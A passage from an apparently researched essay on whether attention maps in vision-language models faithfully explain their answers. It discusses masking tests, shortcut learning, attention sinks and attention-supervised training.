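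This conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the lack of improvement they report is at distances of 40 to 90. They tested each LLaMA model with only two seeds and applied the same change to every head and layer. Kang and colleagues got gains when they changed selected heads and complete failure when they changed all heads, so a uniform change can easily hide an effect that depends on a few heads. A model may also already retrieve everything useful from a comma, in which case attending to it more would not help, even if attending to it less would do harm.

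### What faithfulness implies for the link with accuracy

Higher agreement can explain why some models are more accurate only if the attended evidence contributes to their answers. If the attention is unfaithful, agreement can still predict accuracy, because a third factor, such as a better image encoder or an easier question, may improve both. A developer could then use agreement to guess which model or answer is more reliable, but not to explain why an answer was right.

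The best defence of attention here is that faithfulness comes in degrees. Raw attention averaged over all heads is a poor explanation, but removing certain heads makes a model misplace an object, which is causal evidence that those heads matter. Gradient-weighted maps also pass more deletion tests than raw maps do. Cleaned maps are useful in practice too. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a second look at a crop of the most-attended area, accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points with crops from cleaned maps and 2.9 points with crops from raw maps. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw crop missed the target 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned one.

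Critics can accept all this and still reject most existing correlations, because the studies that found them usually used raw attention weights. Better maps also risk circularity. If a researcher chooses heads because they attend to the marked evidence, high agreement between the maps and that evidence is partly a result of the choice. Only a separate test, such as disabling those heads, can show that the model's answers depend on them.

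If the attention is faithful and an accurate model has low agreement, the model must be using something outside the reference region. This may be a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, which fails when a cow stands on a beach. It may also be a sound strategy that the annotators did not think of, such as recognising tennis from the lines on the court when they marked the racket. Low agreement alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

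Masking can show which region the model needs. The researcher masks the attended region and the reference region separately and compares each result with masking a random area of equal size:

| Attended region masked | Reference region masked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | No effect | The model uses other evidence, and the map shows it |
| No effect | Accuracy falls | The model uses the reference region, and the map misses it |
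| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Each region contains something the model needs |
| No effect | No effect | Either region is enough, or the model doesn't need the image |

Masking both regions at once would help separate the two possibilities in the last row. To tell a shortcut from a sound strategy, the researcher also needs images in which the usual surroundings no longer go with the answer. A model that relies on grass will lose accuracy on cows at the beach, while one that relies on court lines should still recognise tennis in a new stadium.

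Defenders consider attention most valuable when a faithful map has low agreement, because it can reveal a shortcut that the accuracy score hides. They argue that critics who dismiss such a map because it looks wrong confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Critics reply that a map shows at most where a model took information from. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention was on the right region but the model's text gave the wrong attribute. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that invented objects received nearly as much attention as real ones. Researchers therefore need another method to determine what the model found in the highlighted region, even when the map is faithful.

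Training attention to agree with the places people expect can make a map more plausible without making it more faithful. McInerney and colleagues retrained GLoRIA on another dataset and then trained its attention on 30 examples with marked regions, which raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.64. The result shows that a little supervision can move attention towards the expected places, but not that the model relies more on them.

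Attention sinks show that a region can have a large attention weight but contribute little to a head's output. A model can meet an attention target by putting a weight of 0.6 on the marked region in a head where that region's vector has a length of only 0.05, which gives a contribution of 0.03. Another region with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1, more than three times as much, although it looks only one-sixth as bright in the heatmap.

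Defenders of attention as explanation can point to training that changed the model's behaviour as well as its maps. *NAS-PO* (2026) added two components to reinforcement learning, one of which acts on how a VLM distributes its attention over the image. Average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68.0%. The researchers also compared how often the answer changed when they removed the 15% of patches with the most attention and when they removed the 15% with the least. The difference was 0.31 after the new training and 0.13 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The new training had therefore made the answers more dependent on the attended patches, rather than only changing the heatmap.

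Critics can reply that this is evidence of greater faithfulness, not of a benefit from looking where people look. Zhu and colleagues' reward for matching a reference map is more directly relevant, but its effect is hard to interpret. Without that reward, accuracy on V\* was 1.2 points lower, and accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with diagrams, fell from 82.7% to 66.5%. The original VLM had scored 79.2% on MathVista, so most of the difference reflects damage from the rest of the training, which the reward prevented. A wrong-map control would show whether the reward had to point to the right regions to prevent that damage. Researchers could also repeat the masking test before and after training to check whether the model had come to rely on the regions it was trained to highlight.
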